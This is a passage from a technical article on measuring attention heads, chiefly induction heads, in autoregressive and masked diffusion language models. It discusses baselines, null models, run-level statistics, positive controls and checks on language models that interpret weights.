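Even this formula doesn't suit every masked model. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of making predictions. LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, predicts a hidden token at its own position. Dream-7B, which was adapted from an autoregressive model, still predicts each token from the position before it. An induction head in Dream might therefore attend from B, as in an autoregressive model. The training objective alone doesn't determine where a model makes its predictions, so researchers need to check this for each model.

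Even when models share an objective, a low score can also mean that a model copies through a different mechanism. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds a component after the last layer of autoregressive models. It attends to earlier positions and turns its attention weights directly into probabilities for the tokens there, and the model learns when to use these probabilities instead of its usual ones. In models whose attention layers could reach back only 256 tokens, the component raised the average score for finding a seven-digit number in a long text from 14.3 to 99.4. Yet models with the component relied on fewer induction heads than ordinary models, so counting induction heads alone would make them look worse at copying.

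### Chance levels under different attention masks

Two heads that both attend equally to every available position get different prefix-matching scores if one of them can't attend to later positions. With 50 random tokens written twice, a head in an autoregressive model spreads its attention over 51 positions at the start of the second copy and 100 at the end. A head with two-sided attention always spreads it over 100. Their scores are

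$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100}\frac{1}{i} \approx 0.0138 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{100} = 0.0100 .$$

The autoregressive head scores 38% higher, although neither head matches anything. With $N$ tokens in each copy, the scores approach $\ln 2 / N$ for the autoregressive head and $1/(2N)$ for the other, so the gap approaches 39% as sequences get longer.

This hardly matters for a head that scores 0.6, but it matters more when a researcher averages over all the heads in a model, most of which score close to chance, or sets a threshold as a multiple of chance. Xu's attention test for induction heads required 50 times the attention expected under uniform attention. On these sequences, that threshold would be 0.69 for an autoregressive model and 0.50 for a masked one, so a head that scores 0.6 would count as an induction head only in the masked model.

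Small details of the code can have effects of a similar size. The code in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* averages 51 attention weights for each head instead of 50. The extra weight is the attention from the last token of the first copy to the first token of the text, which isn't a match. For uniform attention, this raises the autoregressive score only from 0.0138 to 0.0139. But a head that always attends to the first token scores 0.0196 instead of zero, more than a head with uniform attention.

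Uniform attention is only a rough baseline because many heads concentrate on a few tokens, called attention sinks. In autoregressive models, the usual sink is the first token, which is never the correct target when the code averages the right 50 weights. Rulli and colleagues found that sinks in diffusion models can be anywhere and often move as the model fills in the text. LLaDA's tend to be on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text tokens, while Dream's often start at the rightmost hidden token and move left. A head that puts all its attention on one randomly chosen position would score 0.01 on average. For heads that concentrate on sinks, the diffusion model therefore has the higher chance level, the opposite of what the calculation for uniform attention suggests. A safer baseline to subtract is each head's attention to the same positions in sequences that don't repeat.

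### Measuring what repetition adds

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, compared autoregressive models with masked diffusion models using a score that doesn't depend on where any head attends. They measured how much repetition improves the model's predictions:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\big[\log p(x_i \mid \text{repeated}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{control})\big] .$$

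The control is a non-repeating sequence with the same token at position $i$ and the same positions hidden. The score is measured in nats. If repetition raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the score for that token is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

They trained attention-only models of both types with one, two and three layers and 16 heads per layer, using three random seeds for each type and depth. The two types differed only in their objective and attention mask. Each of the 128 test sequences consisted of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again, and they scored 26 positions in each copy. The autoregressive models received the same sequences with no tokens hidden and predicted each scored token from the tokens before it.

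The scores of the one-layer models of both types stayed close to zero. In the deeper models, induction appeared abruptly after about 8,000 to 24,000 of the 250,000 training steps, and it appeared earlier in the diffusion models. The two-layer diffusion models copied about equally well in both directions, scoring 4.13 nats when copying from earlier text and 4.07 when copying from later text.

Catruna and Radoi tested whether the diffusion models had a better copying mechanism or just more information by varying which of the four tokens on each side of the predicted position were visible. They kept the total number of hidden tokens the same by hiding more or fewer distant ones. The table gives results for two-layer models. The last column is the geometric mean of the factor by which repetition raised the correct token's probability.

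| Model | Visible neighbours | Induction score | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Left | 3.46 | 32 |
| Diffusion | Left | 2.23 | 9 |
| Diffusion | Both sides | 4.39 | 81 |

The diffusion model's advantage comes entirely from using text on both sides of the hidden token. With similar information, it gains less from repetition than the autoregressive model does. The information wasn't quite equal, because the diffusion model could still see tokens five or more positions to the right, but another test suggests that these didn't help much. When only part of the text around the hidden token matched the earlier copy, the score was 0.03 with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side, and longer matches added almost nothing.

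The diffusion model's result may be weaker with left context because only some of its induction heads rely on the left neighbour. The others rely on the right neighbour, so they have nothing to match when the right-hand side is hidden. An autoregressive model can use all its induction heads to match the left neighbour.

The fair comparison depends on the question. The scores with left context show which model makes better use of the same cues, and the score with both sides visible shows how well a diffusion model copies when it can use its full context.

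### How the diffusion models copy

In the first layer, one head attends from the hidden position to the token on its left and another to the token on its right. Heads in the second layer then find the position in the other copy that has the same neighbours and copy its token. Catruna and Radoi tested this by replacing each first-layer head's output with its average at the same position in sequences that don't repeat. The table shows their results for six diffusion models, with scores and losses in nats.

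| Layers | Run | Score | Loss without left-neighbour head | Loss without right-neighbour head | Induction heads | Their attention to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 4 | 0.25–0.42 |
| 2 | B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 | 4 | 0.25–0.43 |
| 2 | C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 4 | 0.34–0.56 |
| 3 | A | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 5 | 0.44–0.63 |
| 3 | B | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 | 4 | 0.56–0.70 |
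| 3 | C | 4.51 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 4 | 0.53–0.65 |

The two drops in score add up to more than the whole score in every model, so they aren't separate shares of it. Catruna and Radoi explain that both ablations disrupt the same copying step in the next layer. Removing one of the weaker heads that attend two positions to the left or right lowers the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

The induction heads are easy to tell apart from other heads. In a text of 512 tokens, uniform attention would give the answer a weight of about 0.002. The highest-scoring head outside the induction group gives it about 0.03, which is 15 times the chance level. The large gap between this head and the induction heads, from 0.03 to 0.25, is therefore better evidence than a comparison with chance alone.

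Catruna and Radoi also gave the models conflicting cues. One earlier passage shared only the hidden token's left neighbour and suggested answer A, while another shared only its right neighbour and suggested B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the left-neighbour head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the right-neighbour head shifted it towards A. This is stronger evidence for two pathways than the losses in the table, because each head pushed the prediction in the expected direction.

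### Why the weights look different too

In the standard weight test for induction heads, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{prev} W_E$, only the key passes through an earlier head, because the query can use the current token's own embedding. In a masked model, every hidden position starts with the same embedding, so the query also has to come from an earlier head. If $W_{OV}^{nb}$ belongs to a head that attends to a neighbour, the corresponding matrix is

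$$W_E^\top\, (W_{OV}^{nb})^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{nb}\, W_E .$$

A head could have large values on the diagonal of this matrix but not on the diagonal of the standard one, so a researcher who ran only the standard test on a masked model could miss its induction heads.

Catruna and Radoi confirmed that the query and key sides both matter by splitting each induction head's attention score into terms according to the sources of its query and key. The term in which the same neighbour head supplies both the query and the key contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4.

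They also examined what one of these heads writes. On a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit. Over the full vocabulary, the head raised the attended token's logit above all others for about one token in five. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of about 50,000, but the head copies less precisely than the small sample might suggest.

This analysis did require some training. To remove LayerNorm, Catruna and Radoi replaced its division with a fixed number, folded the rest into the weights, and briefly retrained the models until their performance recovered. The two-layer models' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) barely changed, from 117.5 to 117.2, but their induction score fell from 4.13 to 3.67. The retrained models still have an induction mechanism, but their weights differ slightly from those of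 the models that Catruna and Radoi compared with the autoregressive ones. They ran this analysis only on diffusion models and took their account of the autoregressive mechanism from earlier work.

### Were the models really matched?

The autoregressive models had a perplexity of 64.5 with two layers. The diffusion models' 117.5 is an upper bound on their true perplexity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The diffusion models may be worse language models overall, which could explain their weaker induction with left context. They also had fewer predictions to learn from, because their training procedure hid about 37% of tokens on average, while the autoregressive models made about 2.7 times as many predictions on the same amount of text. This makes it more striking that induction appeared earlier in the diffusion models.

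Catruna and Radoi's models are small and have no MLP layers, and the test uses only random tokens. The attention mask and the objective also changed together, so the results show only their combined effect. The same is true of *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which holds everything else constant in models with up to 2 billion parameters.

A model with past-only attention can also learn to predict tokens in any order, which would separate the two factors. However, *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that such a model's prediction can depend on the order in which it received the visible tokens. For a ten-token text, a two-sided model has 5,120 predictions to learn, one for each choice of visible tokens and target, while a past-only model has nearly 10 million because each order counts separately. An induction score for such a past-only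 model would have to average over many orders, or it might reflect the one the researcher chose.

### Adapting a score to another objective

It helps to define what a head should accomplish before deciding which attention pattern to look for. Protein language models, for example, read a protein as a sequence of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. Proteins often contain repeated segments, which may differ slightly because of mutations. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend from a position in one segment to the aligned position in the other and copy the amino acid there. They found seven such heads among the 149 that were consistently important in the model ESM-3.

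An induction score that required matching neighbours could have failed on ESM-3. In the test with mutated segments, Pomerants and colleagues hid amino acids next to a mutation, so at least one neighbour differed between the two segments. ESM-3 still predicted 79% of the hidden amino acids correctly. Proteins also have only about 20 common amino acids, so a random sequence of 200 contains any given one about ten times. A matching neighbour is much weaker evidence of a repeat than in text, so a head that does the same job in a protein model has to use more of the surrounding sequence.

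Giving both models the same visible information, as in the comparison with left context, equalises the test but not the training. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes idealised training on sets of $N$ examples of a task. An autoregressive model predicts each answer from the examples before it, which is $N/2$ examples on average. A masked model uses all $N-1$ other examples, so it gets nearly twice as much context per prediction. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the two models' errors that shrink at the same rate, but one model could still be consistently better by a constant factor. Real masked training also hides many tokens at once, which reduces the masked model's advantage in context.

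Another option is to test only examples that both models get right, as Kong and colleagues did when comparing autoregressive models with diffusion models derived from them. This avoids mistaking differences in success for differences in mechanism, but it can exclude informative cases. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, Qwen solved 23.6% of the problems, Dream solved 47.7%, and both solved 20.3%. The shared problems are 86% of those Qwen solved but only 43% of those Dream solved. If Dream's advantage comes from a mechanism it uses on harder problems, this comparison could miss it.

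Each model's control should have the same hidden positions as its test sequence. If the control had more hidden tokens, the induction score would partly measure the resulting drop in the model's confidence. Catruna and Radoi found that hiding additional distant tokens made their diffusion models less certain, raising the entropy of the prediction by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, even though nothing near the predicted position changed. A trained probe could also recover the fraction of hidden tokens from a single position after the first layer. Copying the direction that encodes this fraction from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one moved the entropy, on average, about 40% of the way towards the heavily masked value.

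A researcher should also vary the fraction of hidden tokens and control where they fall. As long as the two nearest tokens on each side stayed visible, the two-layer diffusion models' score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking increased to 90%. When those nearby tokens were hidden, the score fell to about 0.5. If each token is hidden at random, all four neighbours stay visible 52% of the time at a masking rate of 15%, but only 6% of the time at 50%. The same model could therefore seem good or bad at induction depending on the masking rate.

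Diffusion models have another setting with no autoregressive equivalent, the number of steps they take to fill in the text. Kong and colleagues found that Dream's important components for filling a gap were about ten layers earlier than Qwen's when Dream used three steps, but only about three layers earlier when it used two or four. Dream's components were earlier at every setting, as Kong and colleagues emphasise, but the size of the shift clearly isn't stable.

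Some scores apply to only one kind of model and are best reported separately. For example, an autoregressive model can't copy from later text. Giving it a zero for that direction and averaging over both directions would produce 1.73 for the two-layer autoregressive models and 4.10 for the diffusion models. Most of that gap would come from the attention mask, which the researcher chose before training.

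## Which controls separate a learned mechanism from chance?

Even when a score allows a fair comparison of two models, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to what they learned. A head's score also depends on the size of its weights, the test inputs, and the model's random initial weights. Researchers can test these explanations by measuring the score where the hypothesised mechanism is absent and checking that it is high where they know the mechanism is present.

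### Null models

A null model keeps some properties of the real model and destroys others. If a head scores far above the null model, the properties the null model keeps can't explain the head's score. The table lists the main null models for attention heads.

| Null model | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | The architecture and inputs produce the score by themselves | Any weights as large as the trained ones would produce it |
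| Trained weights in shuffled order | The sizes of the individual weights produce it | Any matrix with a few strong directions would produce it |
| Random directions with the same rank and singular values | The number and strength of the head's directions produce it | The head has some other structure that raises the score |
| Inputs without repetition | The head attends to those positions anyway | The head responds to repetition in some other way |
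| Random heads from the same layers, for ablations | Removing any heads from those layers does the same damage | The selected heads matter for all text, not just this task |

Researchers should shuffle the weights in a head's value and output matrices separately, because shuffling the entries of their product would almost certainly give it full rank. The random matrices that Elhelo and Geva used to test MAPS had the same problem.

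To randomise directions, a researcher can multiply the OV matrix by a random rotation on each side. This leaves its rank and singular values unchanged. The choice of rotations matters, as a stream with two dimensions, one per token, can show. A head that doubles whatever it reads has an eigenvalue copying score of 1. Turning only its outputs by 90 degrees gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

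whose eigenvalues are $2i$ and $-2i$, so the score falls to 0. But if we turn the inputs and outputs together, the original matrix doesn't change at all and still scores 1.

Separate rotations test whether a head's outputs are related to its inputs, while a shared rotation tests whether that relation depends on particular tokens. A shared rotation is therefore useful for testing heads that seem to map countries to capitals. It won't lower the score of a head that only passes its input through, but it should sharply lower the score of one that has learned the country-capital relation.

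A null can also be too easy to beat. For a QK matrix with random directions, the symmetry score averages almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}/d$ regardless of the singular values, or 0.0018 at a width of 768. GPT-2 scored 0.15 in Saponati and colleagues' survey, about 80 standard deviations above the null's mean, and BERT-base scored higher still. Training clearly arranged the weights of both models, but beating this null doesn't show which objective favours symmetry.

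Researchers can also return one head to its untrained state inside a trained model. Rivière and Trott (2025) did this in *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how much of the variation in people's relatedness ratings a model's internal vectors explain. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the adjective. At each checkpoint, the researchers reset these heads' query and key weights to their values after the first training step, then did the same to two other heads in that layer. The reset heads still wrote to the residual stream but no longer attended where they had learned to.

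Resetting the selected heads lowered the explained share by about 0.05 more than resetting the others, a large difference given that the share is only 0.15 by the end of training. This makes it unlikely that just any change to the layer would do equal damage. But layer 3 has only four heads, so the two unselected heads were the only available controls, and a random choice of two heads would still pick the most damaging pair one time in six. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, the extra drop averaged only about 0.001 across layers, and there was none in the layer that performed best.

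### Random transformers with interpretable features

Some measurements give high scores to models that have learned nothing. The clearest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large set. A language model reads the text that activates a latent most strongly and writes an explanation, such as "words for family members". It then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples activate the latent. Its score is 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it ranks every correct example above every incorrect one.

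Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

- the model before its first training step
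- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding kept

They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random models' scores overlapped, while the model that received noise scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. A researcher who checked the method only on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe to use on a large one.

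The random versions with trained-size weights were also closer to the trained model than the untrained model was on several other measures. Weights can grow or shrink a lot during training, so an untrained checkpoint differs from a trained one in scale as well as in what it has learned. It is better to use both kinds of null.

A random transformer can score well because it retains information about its input. Every occurrence of "sister" starts with the same vector, and random layers transform that vector in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can then find a latent that is active only on "sister", which is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats. Entropy rose with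 depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. The trained models had more complex latents in later layers, but the usual score didn't reflect this.

These results don't carry over directly to attention heads, because they concern the residual stream and depend on an autoencoder fitted to each model's activations. Prefix matching is also much harder for a random model, since it takes more than recognising a token.

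The risk is greater for measurements that need only token identity or similar embeddings, such as GPT-4o's search for patterns in the tokens that Elhelo and Geva listed for each head. Trained embeddings place related words close together, and a random matrix roughly preserves this closeness, so it would tend to promote the same tokens for related words. Some lists from random heads might therefore look meaningful. Giving the same interpreter lists from heads with random directions would show how often it describes a pattern in them.

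### Matching heads across runs

Heads with the same number don't correspond across seeds, because their order is arbitrary. Swapping two heads' weights within a layer changes their numbers but not what the model computes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways heads in different models can correspond: they may do the same thing, occupy a similar position, develop at a similar time, connect to other heads in a similar way, or have weights with a similar geometry. Two heads may correspond in one of these ways but not in another.

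Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, match heads by where they attend. They give the same prompts to two models and turn each head's attention weights into one long vector per prompt. For each head in the first model, they find the head in the same layer of the second with the highest average cosine similarity. A head's stability is the average of this best similarity over all the other runs:

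$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_{h'}(p)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the number of prompts, and $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$.

Two heads can share a best match, which can make the models seem more alike than they are. In this example, rows are heads in one run and columns are heads in another.

| | Head X | Head Y |
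|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Head B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Heads A and B both match X best, so the average score is 0.85. If each head must have its own partner, the best arrangement pairs A with Y and B with X, and the average falls to 0.70. This one-to-one matching is safer for claiming that a whole set of heads reappears.

Heads that behave differently can also have a high similarity, because attention weights are never negative and the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so its attention is the same in every head. A head with uniform attention and a head that always attends one token back have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a prompt of 5 tokens, 0.54 on 10 tokens and 0.30 on 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of that fall would happen even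 if the heads' behaviour stayed the same.

Untrained models would probably get very high stability scores, because their heads all attend almost uniformly. A high score therefore shows that heads attend similarly across runs, but not that they learned those patterns.

### What repeats from seed to seed

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small autoregressive models in 26 configurations, with 50 runs of each configuration that had two, four or eight layers and five runs of each that used the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

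Middle-layer heads also resembled the other heads in their own layer less than heads in other layers did. This makes the dip in stability harder to interpret, because a head is easier to match when its layer contains many similar heads. Early layers may seem more stable partly for this reason. Allowing matches from any layer raised stability only slightly, so most of the dip doesn't come from heads moving to a neighbouring layer.

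Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, made heads more stable. Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, while hardly changing perplexity. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. Smaller query weights usually give flatter attention, and flat patterns are easier to match, so weight decay may raise the score without making the heads' functions more repeatable. A comparison between objectives could therefore be misleading if only one group of models used weight decay.

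The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the researchers used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of the gap means little. In later layers, removing less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more, although the correlations were small and noisy. This is still a reason not to ignore heads that don't reappear.

The time at which a mechanism forms can vary less between training runs than its location in the model. Trott measured attention to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all of them, the strongest head's attention rose sharply at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, but the heads appeared in different layers.

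Rivière and Trott found that attention from ambiguous words to the words that clarify them changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all nine of their Pythia-14M seeds. The head with the most such attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. If a researcher trained one such model on each of two objectives, that head would be in different layers about half the time even if the objective had no effect on its position.

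### Why the run is the unit of evidence

A model with 144 heads doesn't provide 144 independent tests of its training objective. Its heads all start from the same random draw, train on the same data in the same order and adapt to each other. If an unusual seed makes the QK matrices more symmetric, it may do so in many heads at once.

Suppose the training objective has no effect on head scores. A model's average head score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02, and individual heads vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher trains one masked model and one autoregressive model, each with 144 heads, and compares them using a standard test that treats the heads as independent. The researcher will find a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 1,024 heads per model, the rate rises to about 76%. Adding heads makes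 the estimated difference between these two models more precise, but it does not help show whether the objective caused that difference.

A permutation test avoids this error by using one number per run, such as the average or highest score among its heads. Say three masked runs score 0.42, 0.45 and 0.47, and three autoregressive runs score 0.12, 0.15 and 0.19. If the objective made no difference, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to carry the "masked" label. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and only one gives the masked group the three highest scores. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, the smallest possible with three runs per group.

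| Runs per objective | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

These limits are the same for a model with 10 heads and a model with 10,000. They are also a reason to choose the score in advance. If researchers try ten unrelated scores with three runs per objective, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will separate the groups perfectly in the expected direction by luck. Correcting for even two scores would require a p-value of 0.025, which three runs per objective can't produce.

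If the runs come in pairs that differ only in the factor under study, a permutation test can swap labels only within each pair. Saponati and colleagues trained one pair on each of three datasets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8. If Ettin's encoder scored higher than its paired decoder at all six sizes, the p-value would be 1/64, but the attention mask could still be the cause of the difference.

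The same issue arises when a language model interprets the weights. In one experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude had to decide which of two versions of a small Gemma model had been trained to agree with the user. It was right in all six attempts that used only the weights, which would happen by guessing with probability 1/64 (0.016). But the six attempts covered only three pairs of models, and Claude named the same head in both attempts at each pair. Counting each pair once raises the probability to 1/8 (0.125).

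### Networks with a known mechanism

A low score is evidence against a mechanism only if the measurement would have detected it. To check this, a researcher needs a positive control, a model known to contain the mechanism.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released a set of such models, called InterpBench, in 2024. They start with a program whose steps they know and assign each step to a component of a small transformer. During training, they patch a component's activation from one input to another and train the model to give the answer the program would give if the result of the corresponding step were copied in the same way. If the component has no assigned step, they train the model to give the same answer as before. The finished model should then use only the assigned components. Most of the tasks are simple algorithms, but one model carries out a version of the circuit for the John-and-Mary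 task.

If a measurement misses a head that performs the relevant step in one of these models, a low score in an ordinary model can't show that the step is missing there. But the researcher has to check that the test suits the model, because otherwise a failure shows only that the researcher chose the wrong control. For example, an eigenvalue copying score should be low for a head that compares two positions, and a model with only a few tokens in its vocabulary can't process long sequences of distinct tokens.

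Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence, because its training puts each step in a chosen place, while ordinary training may spread a step over several heads or combine it with other functions. A measurement that finds every known head in InterpBench could still miss a distributed version of the same mechanism.

A comparison between training objectives needs a positive control for each kind of model. Otherwise, a measurement that works only on autoregressive models would show a difference even if the models had learned the same mechanism. Catruna and Radoi's small diffusion models are a good positive control for induction, because ablations have already confirmed which of their heads supply the neighbour information.

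### Checking the interpreter

Expectations can influence how a person or a language model interprets a head. *Same Fix, Different Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Subham Kundu, tests how often this happens. It replicates a study by Takehi and colleagues (2026), who gave the weights of small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked what the networks did. According to Kundu, the original study reported one to four attempts per test, with no stated grading rules and no controls.

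Kundu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote the grading rules for each experiment before making the experiment's first call to the model. The rules set the number of attempts, the accepted answers and the results that would count as a success. He didn't deposit them with anyone else, so readers have to trust the dates in his files.

The experiment on attention heads used three small transformers, each with four layers of six heads, trained to predict one character at a time. One learned from Python code, one from Japanese written in Latin letters and one from English. Claude received the weights without the embedding and unembedding, and was asked to identify the copying heads, the previous-token heads and the training language. It could analyse the weights but not run the network.

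Kundu found the right answers by measuring prefix matching in the complete models. One head in each model scored at least 0.3, and he counted these as the copying heads. For the result to count as a full replication, Claude had to satisfy rules on both language and heads:

- It had to name the language correctly in at least seven of nine runs, including at least two of three for each model.
- It had to include the top copying head in at least two-thirds of attempts on at least two models.
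- Its lists of copying heads needed an average F1 score of at least 0.67. F1 combines the share of named heads that are right with the share of right heads that are named.

If Claude passed the language rule but not the attention-head rules, or the reverse, the result would count as partial. The budget allowed two extra attempts per model, for 15 runs in total.

Claude included the measured copying head in all 15 runs, but it often named other heads too. For the Python model, it named the same four last-layer heads every time, and only one met the threshold. Someone who knew only that copying heads tend to be in later layers could pick four of that layer's six heads at random and include the right one two-thirds of the time. For the Japanese model, Claude named only the correct head, and a random guess within the layer would be right one time in six. For the English model, it most often named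 three heads, and a random choice of three within the layer would include the right one half the time. Random choices of these sizes would include the right head for all three models about one time in 18.

The ranking is much better evidence. In every run, each head Claude named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. Picking heads at random from the last layer would match the top four, the top one and the top three in the three models only once in 1,800 tries. Claude therefore extracted information about copying from the weights, even though its lists were too long. Its average F1 score was 0.70, just above the threshold. Claude had more trouble with previous-token heads. It never found the strongest one in the Python model, which was in the third layer, because it assumed such heads must be in the first.

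Claude answered "English" for the training language in all 15 runs, so it was right only for the English model. If Kundu had tested only that model, he would have seen five correct answers out of five. Claude estimated that the Python model used many more distinct characters than the others, which was evidence against its answer, but still concluded that the text was English.

The overall result was a partial replication. Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts and listed exactly the right copying heads in all three models. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra is better at the task.

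Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks in Kundu's other experiments, but none were transformers, so this is weak evidence about attention heads. Eight were small networks for playing games or controlling simulated vehicles and other simple systems, and two were for generating images. Claude often recognised them by the range of their initial weights or by biases that were exactly zero. Random networks with weights the same size as trained ones, like those Heap and colleagues used, would be a harder test because they would remove these clues.

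Kundu also reordered the hidden units of some trained networks, which changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes. This control was easy to pass, because each input kept the same set of weights and Claude mostly examined the weights one input or output at a time. A harder version for attention heads would apply an invertible change inside each QK and OV pair and check that the interpreter still gives the same answer, as it should if it understands the head.

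### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher thinks that masked training produces next-token heads, which attend from each position to the one immediately after it. Comparing masked and autoregressive models can't disprove this, because an autoregressive model can't attend to the next position, so its heads score zero even before training.

The comparison models also need two-sided attention, to test the training objective separately from the attention mask. The researcher could use prefix models, which attend in both directions over the first half of a text and predict the second half one token at a time. The masked models would have half their tokens hidden, so both groups would make about the same number of predictions. Both groups would also have the same architecture, data, tokenizer and optimiser settings, including weight decay. The researcher would train five models of each type, with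 different seeds.

The score is Trott's measure for previous-token heads with the direction reversed:

$$NT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} A_{i,\,i+1} .$$

The test inputs are sequences of 100 random tokens with nothing hidden, and the prefix models treat the whole sequence as their first half. Uniform attention would score 0.01. A head that splits its attention evenly between the previous and next tokens would score 0.5, so a head must score above 0.5 to count as a next-token head. The comparison uses only the highest head score from each run, regardless of where that head is in the model. Some heads might attend to the next position only from hidden tokens, which prefix models don't have, so the researcher reports scores at hidden positions separately and leaves them out of the comparison.

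Before training, the researcher writes down the prediction that every masked run will have a next-token head and that few or no prefix runs will. They also write down the smallest difference in average score that would matter, say 0.2.

Before comparing the two groups, the researcher checks the measurement. The code should find the previous-token heads in Pythia when the direction is restored. No head in a new model's untrained checkpoint should score much above 0.01. The researcher also randomises the directions in the trained QK matrices while keeping their singular values. If these randomised heads often score above 0.5, perhaps because of how the model encodes positions, the threshold is too low.

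The test compares the real difference between the groups' averages with the differences produced by all 252 ways of labelling five of the ten runs as masked. The p-value is below 0.05 only if the real difference is among the 12 largest. The difference must also be at least 0.2, because a consistent but tiny difference would not support the claim that masked training produces these heads.

A high score shows only where the heads attend, so the researcher also removes them from the masked models by replacing their outputs with averages. If the models use these heads to read the next token, removing them should hurt predictions more when that token is visible than when it is also hidden. The researcher compares this difference with the difference from removing ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Removing previous-token heads should instead hurt predictions more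 when the token on the left is visible.

If the masked runs have next-token heads but removing them causes no such selective damage, the claim about attention holds, but the claim that the models rely on these heads fails. If no masked run has a head that scores above 0.5, even though the same code found Pythia's previous-token heads, the whole prediction fails.

The hypothesis would also fail if both groups had these heads, for example if the masked runs scored between 0.71 and 0.88 and the prefix runs between 0.68 and 0.86. Models that never had to fill in a hidden token would then have learned the same heads, and someone who had compared only masked and autoregressive models would have wrongly credited the masked objective.
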